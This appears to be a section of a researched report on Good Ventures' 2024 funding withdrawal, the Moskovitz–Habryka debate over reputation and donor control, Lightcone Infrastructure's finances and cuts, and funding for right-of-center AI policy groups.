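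Readers took this to mean that the cut was about public relations, and he spent much of the thread trying to correct them. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence mattered too, and that these limited him more than money did. One participant said this looked like backtracking, because he had first talked about reputation and was now talking about limited capacity.

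Moskovitz explained that he had agreed with the sentence because he took the words after "or" to go beyond reputation, and he had been pleased to see someone say so. Habryka's later comments seemed to him to be only about PR, so he concluded that he had been wrong to agree. He added a note to his original comment taking back what he "thought [he] was affirming", because, he said, readers had universally misunderstood it. He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He briefly thought that speaking up at all had been a mistake, then apologized for getting frustrated. Habryka said that he hadn't meant only PR either.

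The correction is mostly fair. Habryka's sentence does have two parts, and elsewhere Moskovitz had written that he could not escape responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". Moskovitz's claim that the digital minds example wasn't about reputation is less convincing, because the example concerned what outsiders would think of AI safety and he had introduced it as a harm to a brand. Perhaps he meant only that it wasn't about his own reputation. He later said that he had raised the example to show that his motives weren't all selfish. He also said that he included digital minds in his moral concern and wasn't arguing that the work did harm on balance.

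He objected to people treating reputation as the whole explanation, though he never said it played no part. His other comments support his objection.

### Whether the cut would help the movement

If Good Ventures made the cut partly for the sake of reputation, it was unclear whether the cut would help. One commenter said that most, and perhaps all, of the bad press about effective altruism in the past year had concerned work that Good Ventures would continue to fund. The only possible exception the commenter could think of was Wytham Abbey. Journalists had written about AI extinction risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy, but the commenter had seen only minor, offhand remarks about digital sentience.

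Moskovitz agreed that there would still be a lot of negative attention, but said he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR", meaning that a smaller target was still an improvement. The commenter had the stronger case on animals and digital minds, because the opposing argument relied on stories that journalists might write one day. Someone who cared about the animal work said that it had never run into PR trouble and that people merely perceived it as a risk. On digital minds, a forum user, Nick Laing, said that even his highly educated friends found research on the welfare of future AI systems very strange. He thought he could write a pretty good hit piece about rich people in Silicon Valley who put their digital minds hobby ahead of millions of real minds suffering now. For the rationality community, however, the Guardian's article is a clear counterexample to the commenter's claim.

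Habryka thought the cut would do active damage. He said that a very substantial part of the money from other donors was "downstream" of the weirder work, and named Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In his view, open inquiry into subjects such as wild animal suffering, decision theory and mind uploading had played a major role in attracting all three, as had organizations such as LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy had at times supported that work, so he thought withdrawing would make the field less attractive to similar donors in the future.

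Moskovitz found it "pretty counterintuitive" that the three would not have been involved without Open Philanthropy. He thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition, and he had watched the movement become less and less appealing to other funders. But he admitted he had no good way to settle the matter.

It is quite plausible that unusual ideas attracted these unusual donors, but much less clear that *Open Philanthropy's grants* for those ideas did, and the exchange mixed the two claims together. Neither man quoted the three donors on why they give. Moskovitz also named no funders when he gave his impression that others were losing interest. He suggested that Habryka might treat his departure as evidence of how these ideas struck a funder, rather than conclude that the funder was wrong. Habryka agreed that some update of that kind was appropriate.

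An animal welfare advocate gave a better-supported version of Habryka's argument. The advocate said that wild animal welfare began within effective altruism as a PR risk, and was extremely confident that Wild Animal Initiative would not exist without that early work. The organization now looked like a normal scientific research group to almost any outsider. A funder that avoids odd ideas will miss some that would have seemed normal within a few years.

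Everyone favored more donors as a remedy, but one commenter expected other funders to care less than Good Ventures about the movement's image. FTX had been a second big funder, and its money had quickly gone to projects that looked bad and, in the commenter's opinion, were bad. News articles described Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue whether or not Open Philanthropy paid for it. The commenter wanted both better PR and more varied funding, but doubted that the movement would get both.

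Moskovitz answered that spreading risky work across funders would reduce some of the risks, some of the time. He was also counting on new donors to share the work of making decisions, persuading people and defending grants. But his own experience supported the objection. He had told Habryka that the existence of another foundation, FTX, had not protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. More donors could plausibly save him time and worry, but they would do much less to stop strangers from blaming him for what other people funded.

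### The endowment proposal

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give up control without ending the funding by making one large payment to a legally independent organization, which would make its own grants. That organization could spend the money quickly and then dissolve, or pay it out over many years. If it funded something weird, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could say that they had no control over the decision.

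Open Philanthropy's staff had talked Moskovitz out of this idea, and he thought they had been right about the blame. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019, Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz did not vote for Boudin, or in the recall election at all. Even so, he said, people in the city knew him and his wife as Boudin's supporters and largely reviled them for it. A public statement setting out the facts had helped only a little.

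If one unconnected grant could do that, an endowment that existed to fund controversial work would hardly do better. A later Fox News story is a partial parallel. Open Philanthropy had spun off its criminal justice program into a separate organization, Just Impact. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Fox still reported criticism of it and of Moskovitz, its main funder, over grants to groups that wanted to defund the police. The story gives some support to his worry about political exposure, but it is weaker evidence about endowments because it seems to concern grants from before the split.

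Habryka accepted the point about blame but still wanted an endowment. He disliked donors using intermediaries to avoid being associated with work they wanted to support, because it reduced trust. But an endowment would have created a really independent funder, and Moskovitz had said he wanted more of those. Habryka did not think the remaining risk to the couple's reputation was a good altruistic argument against an endowment, though he added that it was their money.

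He was right that the Boudin story addresses only part of the case. An endowment would have spared Moskovitz from choosing grants, which was a large part of the burden he complained of. It would not have helped him avoid paying for things he loathed, since the money would still have been his. Habryka thought it was now too late for an endowment. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible.

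Moskovitz preferred that new donors join Open Philanthropy. He said that his apparent power over it came from the lack of other donors for the weird work, not from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave its board. Habryka doubted that leaving the board would be enough. He thought a new donor could never be sure that the staff weren't still protecting Moskovitz's interests, and that the new donor's grants would still reflect on Moskovitz. If a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, Habryka thought it would be best for some of the staff to leave and set up a separate organization for them. Another commenter found this too pessimistic, and guessed that many think tanks had started with a single funder and later advised many.

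### Habryka's account in 2025

By April 2025, when he recorded a podcast episode, Habryka had developed this worry about the staff into a broader explanation. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* summarizes him as saying that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation, which tightly constrained Open Philanthropy. Habryka claimed that a grant therefore had to be *obviously* low-risk, since the staff had little chance to argue for exceptions. Under such a rule, the staff would drop a safe project if its safety took ten minutes to explain.

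The second step has some independent support, because Berger had announced a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' bandwidth. Moskovitz had disputed the first step, about motive. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. The hosts and Habryka were both unhappy with how one-sided the result was. In the LessWrong discussion of the episode, Habryka also wrote that he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even setting aside the constraints from Good Ventures, though he was much less confident of that.

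In the same discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a reader complained that the summary left out important nuance, mostly making Moskovitz look bad. This reader tentatively suggested that Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for where the money went, found it draining to answer for things he had no time to examine, and hoped other donors would share the load. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the main points, and seemed uncomfortable acknowledging all the implications of what he had said. As a compromise, another reader suggested that Moskovitz cared less about reputation itself than about its benefits, such as political influence and less time spent dealing with critics.

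The compromise covers much of what Moskovitz wrote, but not his remark about paying for a platform. By his account, he would have minded the grant even if Good Ventures could have made it in complete secrecy, with no risk to its reputation and nothing for anyone to defend. A forum commenter who admitted to knowing little of the background made a related criticism of Habryka, saying that he tended to turn disagreements about what was right into disagreements about motive, in which he cared about the truth and his opponents cared about appearances. The comment is not evidence of what Moskovitz felt, but it raises the possibility, which the podcast's summary leaves out, that he simply thought some of what he had paid for was wrong.

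One reader who did not sympathize with Habryka called the transcript "a self-indulgent whinge" and said that it could by itself explain why the two organizations had no interest in funding Lightcone.

### The donor's right and the effect on AI risk

Hardly anyone in these exchanges denied that the couple could spend their money as they liked. Even conflictaverse, who had disputed Berger's account of what staff were telling grantees, called Moskovitz's reluctance to pay for people he loathed "eminently reasonable" and was disappointed only about the areas themselves. Moskovitz was entitled to leave out of tiredness or distaste, even if he was wrong about the press, but that does not make the decision a good one. One participant pointed out that many big donors have the same freedom and thought all of them should get more scrutiny.

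A grant's effect on AI risk is a separate question, because it doesn't depend directly on how Moskovitz feels about the grant. A research forum can help people understand dangerous AI systems whether or not its funder is comfortable with its other users. Moskovitz more or less conceded this when he said that he would rather forgo potential value than continue as before.

His one argument that bears directly on AI was that AI safety, for the time being, deserved a larger share of the scarce attention he and his colleagues could give. If attention was what limited their work on AI, dropping work on shrimp and insects could have made room for more of it. The argument is much weaker for dropping Lightcone, whose work was already part of AI safety. The attention saved would have to be worth more than the work lost, and he did not try to show that it was.

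Habryka's main argument was that AI risk was too complicated for a funder "to enshrine what conclusions people are allowed to reach". He said the people he knew who studied digital minds did so because of their models of how AI would develop. He expected their findings to matter for technical choices, including in AI control, which tries to get safe and useful work out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. He wanted funders to consider whether people reasoned consistently, predicted accurately and had a record of improving the field's ability to take new opportunities, rather than distant effects on one donor's reputation.

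Habryka also thought the policy would worsen the reputational problems it was meant to reduce. He claimed that it most hurt the people who had done the most for the movement's reputation after FTX collapsed, but he didn't name them, so this is hard to check. He also argued, less confidently, that a donor who visibly gives in to reputational threats may invite more of them.

On AI risk, Habryka had the better argument about excluding whole groups by association. Moskovitz never claimed that the rationality community's work on AI was bad, and he allowed that funding the community might do good on balance. His best reply was that a broader, more respectable coalition would eventually do more for AI safety than the excluded groups could. He believed something like this, and it could be true, particularly in politics, where allies matter a lot. But he offered it as an intuition and said he could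 not resolve the disagreement.

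## Lightcone and other rationality groups, 2022 to 2025

Among these groups, Lightcone Infrastructure's losses are the easiest to trace because Habryka has published its accounts in fundraising appeals. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a companion site for technical research) and the Lighthaven venue. Good Ventures' decision in June 2024 cost it a good deal of funding, but Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw support a year earlier, and the collapse of FTX did at least as much damage.

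### An exit grant in 2023

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years in general support for Lightcone, which at the time also ran shared offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. An exit grant is a final payment meant to give a group time to replace a departing funder.

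Open Philanthropy had therefore stopped supporting both Lighthaven and Lightcone's work on tools for other donors before Good Ventures announced anything. This fits Habryka's recollection that Open Philanthropy told him in spring 2023 that it would fund only LessWrong. Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for the exit grant. Tuna and Moskovitz probably didn't prompt it, since even Habryka dates their closer involvement to mid-2023 at the earliest. Open Philanthropy's staff may have decided that Lighthaven, like Wytham Abbey later, didn't meet the higher funding bar they set after FTX's collapse, but this is a guess.

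In June 2024, Lightcone lost the chance to renew its LessWrong funding. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, his appeal to donors late that year, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone.

He also claimed that most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI safety thought LessWrong was very much worth funding. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on several of the earlier Lightcone grants, commented on the appeal that he thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he wrote that because Good Ventures had left the whole area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided. Rose's account is more reliable because he had direct knowledge of the process. Excluding the exit grant, the 2023 funding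 came to about $1.3 million a year. That is a reasonable estimate of what the June 2024 decision cost Lightcone if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have renewed in full, but it is too high if Open Philanthropy would have given less.

### What FTX cost

The FTX Future Fund had been one of Lightcone's three big funders, along with Open Philanthropy and SFF. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sued Lightcone to get its money back. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received, and spent another 15% on lawyers. It kept only about a third of the money, most of which it had presumably already spent. Habryka said the case also took up most of his energy for a year.

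Lightcone did not have $1.7 million, so Tallinn and SFF's parent organization provided it, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of each grant that SFF's process recommended for Lightcone, until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million. This halved the funding from SFF, Lightcone's only remaining large funder. SFF was already an awkward source because about half of its project evaluators had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone, often over friendships with its staff.

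Habryka estimated "extremely roughly" that, compared with 2022, two thirds of Lightcone's funders had dropped out completely and another sixth of its funding would go toward paying for work it had done under an FTX grant, leaving one sixth. He treated the three funders as equal in size, which is surely a simplification. On his figures, FTX accounts for the loss of half of the original funding (its own third, plus the sixth withheld from SFF's grants) and Open Philanthropy for the loss of a third. Lightcone lost part of Open Philanthropy's third in 2023.

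The timing also suggests that the June 2024 decision was not the main cause of Lightcone's cuts. Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million, and Habryka said most of the changes behind this happened in 2023. Individual donors helped it through that year. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each, the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Habryka put in about $300,000 of his own money, from cryptocurrency that had risen in value.

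### The cost of Lighthaven

Lightcone bought the hotel that became Lighthaven for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. The mortgage interest is $1 million a year. Habryka started the project when money for AI safety was much easier to get. FTX did not pay for the venue directly, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Habryka never expected the project to break even, and the original plan was for donors to cover a shortfall of about $1 million a year.

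In 2024 the venue earned about $1.8 million from renting out its space and spent $1.6 million on upkeep and $1 million on interest, so it lost about $800,000. Habryka predicted that it would break even in 2025, but it lost about $400,000 on revenue of $3.2 million. Its costs included about $300,000 in property tax, which Lightcone hoped to get back through an exemption it had applied for.

Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting Lighthaven in 2023, so Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal did not cause these losses. The mortgage did, however, make losing the LessWrong money more dangerous. A forum can lay off some programmers when its budget shrinks, but Lightcone still owed a fixed $1 million a year, and Habryka said that missing a payment would lead to something close to bankruptcy. One donor who cared mainly about the website worried that Lighthaven's finances would endanger the site.

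Habryka replied that the opposite was true, because Lighthaven nearly paid for itself and most of the donations went to LessWrong and the rest of Lightcone's staff. He left out a postponed interest payment due that year. A colleague counted that payment and the staff time spent on the venue, and calculated that a little under half of the year's donations would go to Lighthaven. Both men expected the share to fall in later years, and in 2025 the venue's ordinary loss was small compared with the $1.7 million that Lightcone's other work needed.

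### Two appeals to the public

When Habryka launched his appeal in late 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed about $3 million for the next 12 months. Two thirds of that was for mortgage interest, because two payments fell in that period, one postponed from November 2024 to March 2025 and another due in November 2025. The rest was mostly salaries. Habryka estimated that laying off all the specialist programmers and a third of the core staff would cut spending by only about 20%.

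The appeal raised just over $2 million. A donor who goes by drethelin made the first donation, $150,000, and Lightcone named a garden at Lighthaven after them. At least one other person gave $100,000. Many LessWrong readers gave between $10 and a few thousand dollars, and several said in the comments that the site had led them to work on AI safety. The total was about $1 million short. Further grants in mid-2025 from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism community projects, allowed Lightcone to make the postponed payment without borrowing against a building it owned next door.

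Habryka was asking for donations again in December 2025, when Lightcone had less than a month's spending in the bank. He wanted $2 million to carry on as before, and ideally $3 million. If Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, he expected to shut it down and sell Lighthaven. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations, up to a limit. The rate would have been 25% without the FTX advance, so a lawsuit over money from 2022 was still halving Lightcone's SFF funding.

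Scott Alexander promoted this appeal to his blog's readers in *Open Thread 413*. One couple gave $100,000, about twice what they had given the year before. Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page on every.org, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, recorded $1,457,155 in donations. The appeal's total may be higher, because large donors could also send money directly.

The table lists the Good Ventures grants alongside the other money that Habryka and Open Philanthropy reported. It is incomplete. For example, it omits SFF's yearly grants. It also splits the proceeds of the first appeal between 2024 and 2025.

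| Year | New Good Ventures grants | Other income on record | Lightcone's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.5 million over two years | FTX Future Fund (Lightcone later paid back about half) and SFF | About $8 million a year before the cuts |
| 2023 | $2.96 million over two years, including the $370,000 exit grant | $1 million each from Buterin and McCaleb; about $300,000 from Habryka; $150,000 from Alexander and LaVictoire together | Falling to about $3 million a year |
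| 2024 | None | $1.8 million in Lighthaven revenue; the first donations to an appeal that raised just over $2 million | $800,000 for Lighthaven's loss, plus LessWrong and other work |
| 2025 | None | $3.2 million in Lighthaven revenue; about $3.1 million in donations, including the rest of the first appeal | $3.1 million beyond Lighthaven's revenue, $1 million of it for the postponed interest |
| 2026, as planned in December 2025 | None expected | At least $1.46 million from the second appeal | About $2 million beyond Lighthaven's revenue |

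In 2025, donors gave Lightcone more than twice what the 2023 LessWrong funding had provided per year, and in that sense they replaced the money Good Ventures withdrew. But a two-year grant lets an organization plan, while Lightcone now had to persuade hundreds of people to give again every winter. Habryka wrote its two main appeals, each many thousands of words long, while also running the organization.

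The experience also changed what money he was willing to take. In the discussion of the second appeal, he said he intensely regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy. Employees of the leading AI companies were about to become a very large source of donations, and he did not want them to supply more than about 40% of Lightcone's budget. He expected that their views would be strongly correlated and that relying on them would therefore create unspoken pressure not to disagree. When a reader suggested planning for a new AI safety forum that Open Philanthropy would be willing to fund, he rejected the idea because he did not want such a forum to depend on "random US political drama".

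### What Lightcone cut, kept and began

Lightcone made its largest cuts in 2023 or soon after. It closed the shared offices, and another group, FAR AI, later opened similar ones. In 2024 Lightcone cut salaries in half on average for at least six months, and Habryka stopped taking a salary. The pay cuts began around the time of Good Ventures' announcement, but Habryka did not say which of the losses had forced them.

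Lightcone also did less to help other donors give. By its own count, the S-process had distributed over $100 million in five years, and Lightcone's application on Manifund put the grants from its Lightspeed round at about $8 million. Habryka said that the biggest obstacle to this work was finding money for Lightcone itself, since he felt uncomfortable applying to funds that he helped to run. In 2025 Lightcone did little to develop it further, which he blamed largely on a lack of funding. This is probably the most costly cut for the wider field, because a better system for new donors would have reduced everyone's dependence on Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for it in 2023, though, so the June 2024 decision only made an existing problem worse. (Lightcone returned to this work in 2026 with a funding round called Lightcone Commons.)

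Another plan stalled for different reasons. When the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed in 2024, Habryka wanted to create a successor in Berkeley for open-ended research on humanity's future. He said the FTX lawsuit had made Lightcone a bad home for it. By the end of 2025 he was still thinking about the idea but no longer liked how he had framed it.

LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Lighthaven all survived. Lightcone also started LessOnline, an annual festival for bloggers, and Inkhaven, a month-long residency where 41 writers each had to publish something every day. It also began doing design work to help other people present their arguments about AI.

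The best known of these projects is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human control. The AI Futures Project made the forecasts, wrote the scenario and published it in April 2025, and Lightcone built the website. About 5 million people visited the site that year, and according to Habryka, the US vice president read the scenario. Habryka gave Lightcone about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, while the AI Futures Project's estimate was closer to 15%. The AI Futures Project paid Lightcone about $100,000, less than the work cost in staff time.

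Lightcone also built the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In one week in October, it built another for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to take more popular positions. Habryka called the second website a weird project for Lightcone, but thought that better American government would improve humanity's chances. *Deciding to Win* asked him to add a note saying that hiring Lightcone did not imply endorsement of its other activities or philosophical views. The client was happy to use Lightcone's work but wary of the association, which was close to the problem that Moskovitz had described.

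Despite losing Good Ventures' funding, Lightcone worked on the most widely read AI project it has been part of. It is less clear what Lightcone would have done with another $1.3 million a year, though Habryka wanted to hire one or two more people and build AI tools for LessWrong's readers and writers.

### Whether Lightcone was a good place to give

Habryka told donors he thought no organization had done more per dollar than Lightcone to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe in the previous five years, though he said he was not very confident of this. His best evidence came from two surveys in which Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing good work on catastrophic risks what had helped them get there. Open Philanthropy combined the answers to the first survey, in 2020, with its own view of how valuable each person's work would be. By this measure, LessWrong cost $46 per point of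 impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours.

The 2023 survey reported only how often people mentioned each influence. Habryka divided the mentions by his estimates of each group's budget and found Lightcone slightly ahead of 80,000 Hours, with 6.8 mentions per million dollars compared with 6.4. He rightly called this an abuse of the numbers, since a small error in either budget would reverse the order. Still, the comparison suggests that LessWrong was competitive with groups that Good Ventures kept funding.

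Rose, whose team ran the surveys, thought this kind of calculation broadly made sense but had two reservations. The surveys would miss most of the harm a group did, because Open Philanthropy invited people who had turned out well by its standards. They also measured the average value of past spending, while donors need to know the value of additional money. LessWrong's users write most of its content for free, so Rose expected the value of each extra dollar to fall much faster there than at many other groups, perhaps 3 to 10 times faster, though he stressed that he had made the numbers up. He still thought readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options.

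Several critics thought Lightcone spent too much. One, who used a pseudonym because they were uncomfortable asking, noted that it had budgeted $1.4 million for six people and asked whether it had considered halving their pay. Habryka replied that it already had. The $1.4 million also covered taxes, insurance, food and office space, and ordinary salaries were about 20% lower. His policy had been to pay about 70% of what someone could earn in industry, and he expected to lose staff if the cuts lasted.

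Mikhail Samin, a former donor who wrote a case against giving to Lightcone, doubted that LessWrong should need many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. He was right that keeping a website online is cheap. The budget Lightcone posted on Manifund lists about $100,000 a year for LessWrong's hosting and software, and $1.3 million for core staff. The disagreement is over how many people the site needs. Habryka had made his case to an earlier critic, who thought new features might be making LessWrong worse. He pointed out that the original LessWrong kept its servers and moderators but stopped developing its software, and that readers soon left. He expected the same within three or four years if development slowed sharply. The critic found this persuasive and became more optimistic about funding the site.

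Other people wanted to fund LessWrong but not Lightcone's venue. One critic wanted the opposite, and thought that LessWrong encouraged groupthink and had drawn readers away from independent blogs. Another commenter tested the claim about blogs by counting comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog before and after LessWrong's revival. The blog had about as many as before (259 on one series of posts in 2020, against 284 in early 2017), and the LessWrong copies of the same posts had more than doubled the total discussion. The count covers only one blog, and a popular one. Habryka said that he could not really let donors choose between the projects, because the same few people worked on all of them.

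Samin objected mainly to who Lightcone was willing to do business with. Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke. By Samin's account, Habryka said he would rent the venue to AI companies even if they used it to recruit people to build more capable systems, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. Samin said that hearing this made some of his friends regret their donations, because they had thought they were supporting a place that worked against the danger from AI. The venue's website described it as a space for improving humanity's long-term trajectory. The objection is serious for donors who feel that way, though renting to people Habryka disagrees with is consistent with his view that a good platform will carry people its creators despise.

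Samin also accused Habryka of being untrustworthy with confidences. He had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping this would help them cooperate, and afterwards asked him to use the information only for that purpose. By Samin's account, Habryka answered a week later that he had already told some people and had never agreed to keep it secret. Samin did not say what the plans were or whose. Two forum readers who also advised against donating to Lightcone said this part of his case was too vague to assess.

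One person who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give to the second appeal in 2025, for a different reason. They told Habryka that LessWrong deserved money but that they felt "pretty meh" about most of Lightcone's other work, including the influence campaigns and the work for Democrats. They also thought it was fragile for Lightcone to put so much effort into helping a coalition that would not mention it by name.

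### SPARC and ESPR

Much less is known about the other rationality groups. Most claims that they lost funding come from lists Habryka posted in comments on LessWrong. The longest was of groups he had admired and thought could not get Open Philanthropy's money at the time, for whatever reason. He said Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of them in 2022, directly or indirectly. But the list included the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, and the Alignment Research Center, which he said was avoiding the money because of a conflict of interest. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence that a group lost a grant because of the June 2024 decision.

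The evidence of lost funding is best for SPARC, a two-week summer program in applied reasoning for talented high-school students. In August 2022 it received a two-year grant of $700,000, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*. When that grant ended, two months after the announcement, SPARC received a final $180,000, which Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* calls an exit grant. The loss is therefore certain even without Habryka's account.

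The reason is less certain. The timing fits the June decision closely, but SPARC may have lost the money because it was high-school outreach rather than because it was a rationality group. Poor results are unlikely to have been the reason. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, SPARC cost only $9 per point of impact, a fifth of LessWrong's figure and the lowest in the table that Habryka reproduced. He noted that volunteers did most of SPARC's work and that the estimate left out the cost of their time. Even so, if Open Philanthropy's measure was even roughly right, Good Ventures stopped funding an unusually cost-effective program.

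ESPR, a similar European program for mathematically talented people aged 16 to 20, had received much more. Open Philanthropy recommended $4.715 million for its general support, including a residency in London for former students. The grant probably dates from 2022 or 2023, because Open Philanthropy described the program it came from in the same words it used for Lightcone's grants in those years. Habryka said he knew ESPR had since lost access to the money. He may well have been right, since ESPR was similar to SPARC. But his statement is the only evidence of the loss, and a grant of that size could have kept ESPR going for some time after any decision to stop funding it.

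### Groups with only a third party's word

Habryka said the Czech groups that were cut off included Epistea, a Prague organization, and its FixedPoint project. The Czech groups were one of the few clusters of such groups outside the United States and Britain. Habryka did not specify which grants had ended or how much money was involved, and nobody from the Czech groups confirmed his claim in the exchanges about the cut.

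The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking, also handled money for other groups, so a grant in its name could have paid for something other than its workshops. It was Lightcone's legal parent until Lightcone set up its own nonprofit, and the 2022 grant for SPARC also went through it. Habryka listed CFAR among the groups that could no longer get funding, but he did not say when its own workshops had last received any. Without that date, it is unclear whether CFAR lost funding because of the June decision or would have received none anyway.

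It is similarly unclear whether the withdrawal affected MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organizations. Habryka wrote that MIRI could not get money from Open Philanthropy, but he did not say that it had been receiving any in 2024. By then MIRI had also moved from research toward public advocacy, another kind of work that he guessed Open Philanthropy would rarely fund. Open Philanthropy might therefore not have funded MIRI even without the ban on the rationality community.

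Non-Trivial was a program for school students, not really a rationality group. Todd named it in December 2024 as an example of the high-school outreach that Good Ventures had stopped funding. As with Leaf, the cause may have been a separate policy on work with minors.

None of these groups described its own losses in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Even Lightcone appeared there mainly because someone else repeated what Habryka had said. That person added that Manifund, Manifest and the prediction market company Manifold had never received Open Philanthropy money. They suspected that by the time the three were established enough to apply, Open Philanthropy saw them as too great a reputational risk, partly because of Manifest's speakers. If so, the concern about reputation behind the cut also affected groups that Open Philanthropy had never funded.

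## AI policy groups on the political right, 2024 to 2025

Public records show only one think tank on the American right losing Good Ventures' money for AI work. People mostly argued about what Good Ventures would not fund, and whether those limits had discouraged people from starting other groups.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

Habryka made the broadest claim in a LessWrong comment written before the November 2024 election. He said that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He thought this was because Moskovitz was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. Habryka said he was partly speculating, and he gave no examples of affected groups because he had heard about them privately.

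A reader asked how this fit with the Horizon Fellowship, a nonpartisan program that places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Habryka then narrowed his claim, agreeing that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan groups and did not require ties to the left. He thought many of its staff would love to fund more work on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints set "relatively hard lines". He suspected that Horizon's funding was safe partly because the program was quiet and professional. He thought that funding could be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the program, but not if a prominent Democrat did the same.

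Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, wrote in a late 2024 post that his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to "several funders". After a commenter noted that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team some time ago that it did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were somewhat fuzzy, might shift, and were pretty far from what Habryka had described. Someone asked which kinds he meant, but he does not seem to have answered.

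By then the two men agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both thought that Good Ventures would fund nonpartisan groups that worked with Republicans, but not some openly conservative advocacy. They disagreed about how much conservative work it would not fund.

Another LessWrong commenter, who was less bothered than Habryka by Open Philanthropy playing politics, doubted that the bipartisan groups filled the gap. The commenter suggested asking what share of a "bipartisan" group's staff was Republican, and wrote that some groups staffed almost entirely by Democrats engaged seriously with both parties, but others had few Republican contacts and little interest in Republican ideas. Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI policy were personally left of center and had left-of-center networks, which he said made work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected.

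### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a self-described center-right think tank, lost its grant. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, took its present name in 2023, and is now based in Washington. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for FAI's research and advocacy on AI safety policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation*. In July 2024, a month after the withdrawal announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended another $423,500 for the same work. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) calls this an exit grant but gives no reason for the exit.

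Todd wrote in December 2024 that Good Ventures had stopped funding "many Republican-leaning think tanks", and gave FAI as his example. He was well placed to know about FAI's funding because he had just served as an evaluator in SFF's 2024 round, in which FAI was an applicant. Given his account and the timing, FAI probably lost its support because of the June decision.

The word "many" is harder to check because Todd named no other think tank, and no other conservative AI policy group has a public record of a Good Ventures grant ending. He may have known of more from confidential applications, and he may also have been counting groups that had never received a grant and now had no prospect of one.

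In the November 2024 thread on lost funding, commenters looked for grants that would disprove Habryka's claim. One pointed to three grants for immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had been willing to work with the right in other fields, but not what Good Ventures would fund in AI policy after June 2024. Open Philanthropy had also spun off its whole criminal justice program, so the end of its grants in that field is not evidence that groups were excluded for their politics.

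Habryka gave OpenAI's o1-preview model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-center political group in the United States. The model found none among 151 grants. But a complete list would have included FAI's exit grant, so either the spreadsheet was out of date or the model missed it. The search also could not show whether Open Philanthropy had turned such groups down or they had never applied.

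The commenter who raised the Niskanen grants thought Habryka had misread the motive, and that the objection was to racist views in the rationality community, not to conservatism. That may explain the exclusion of Lightcone, but it doesn't easily explain the exit from FAI, a Washington policy group that nobody in these exchanges accused of anything similar.

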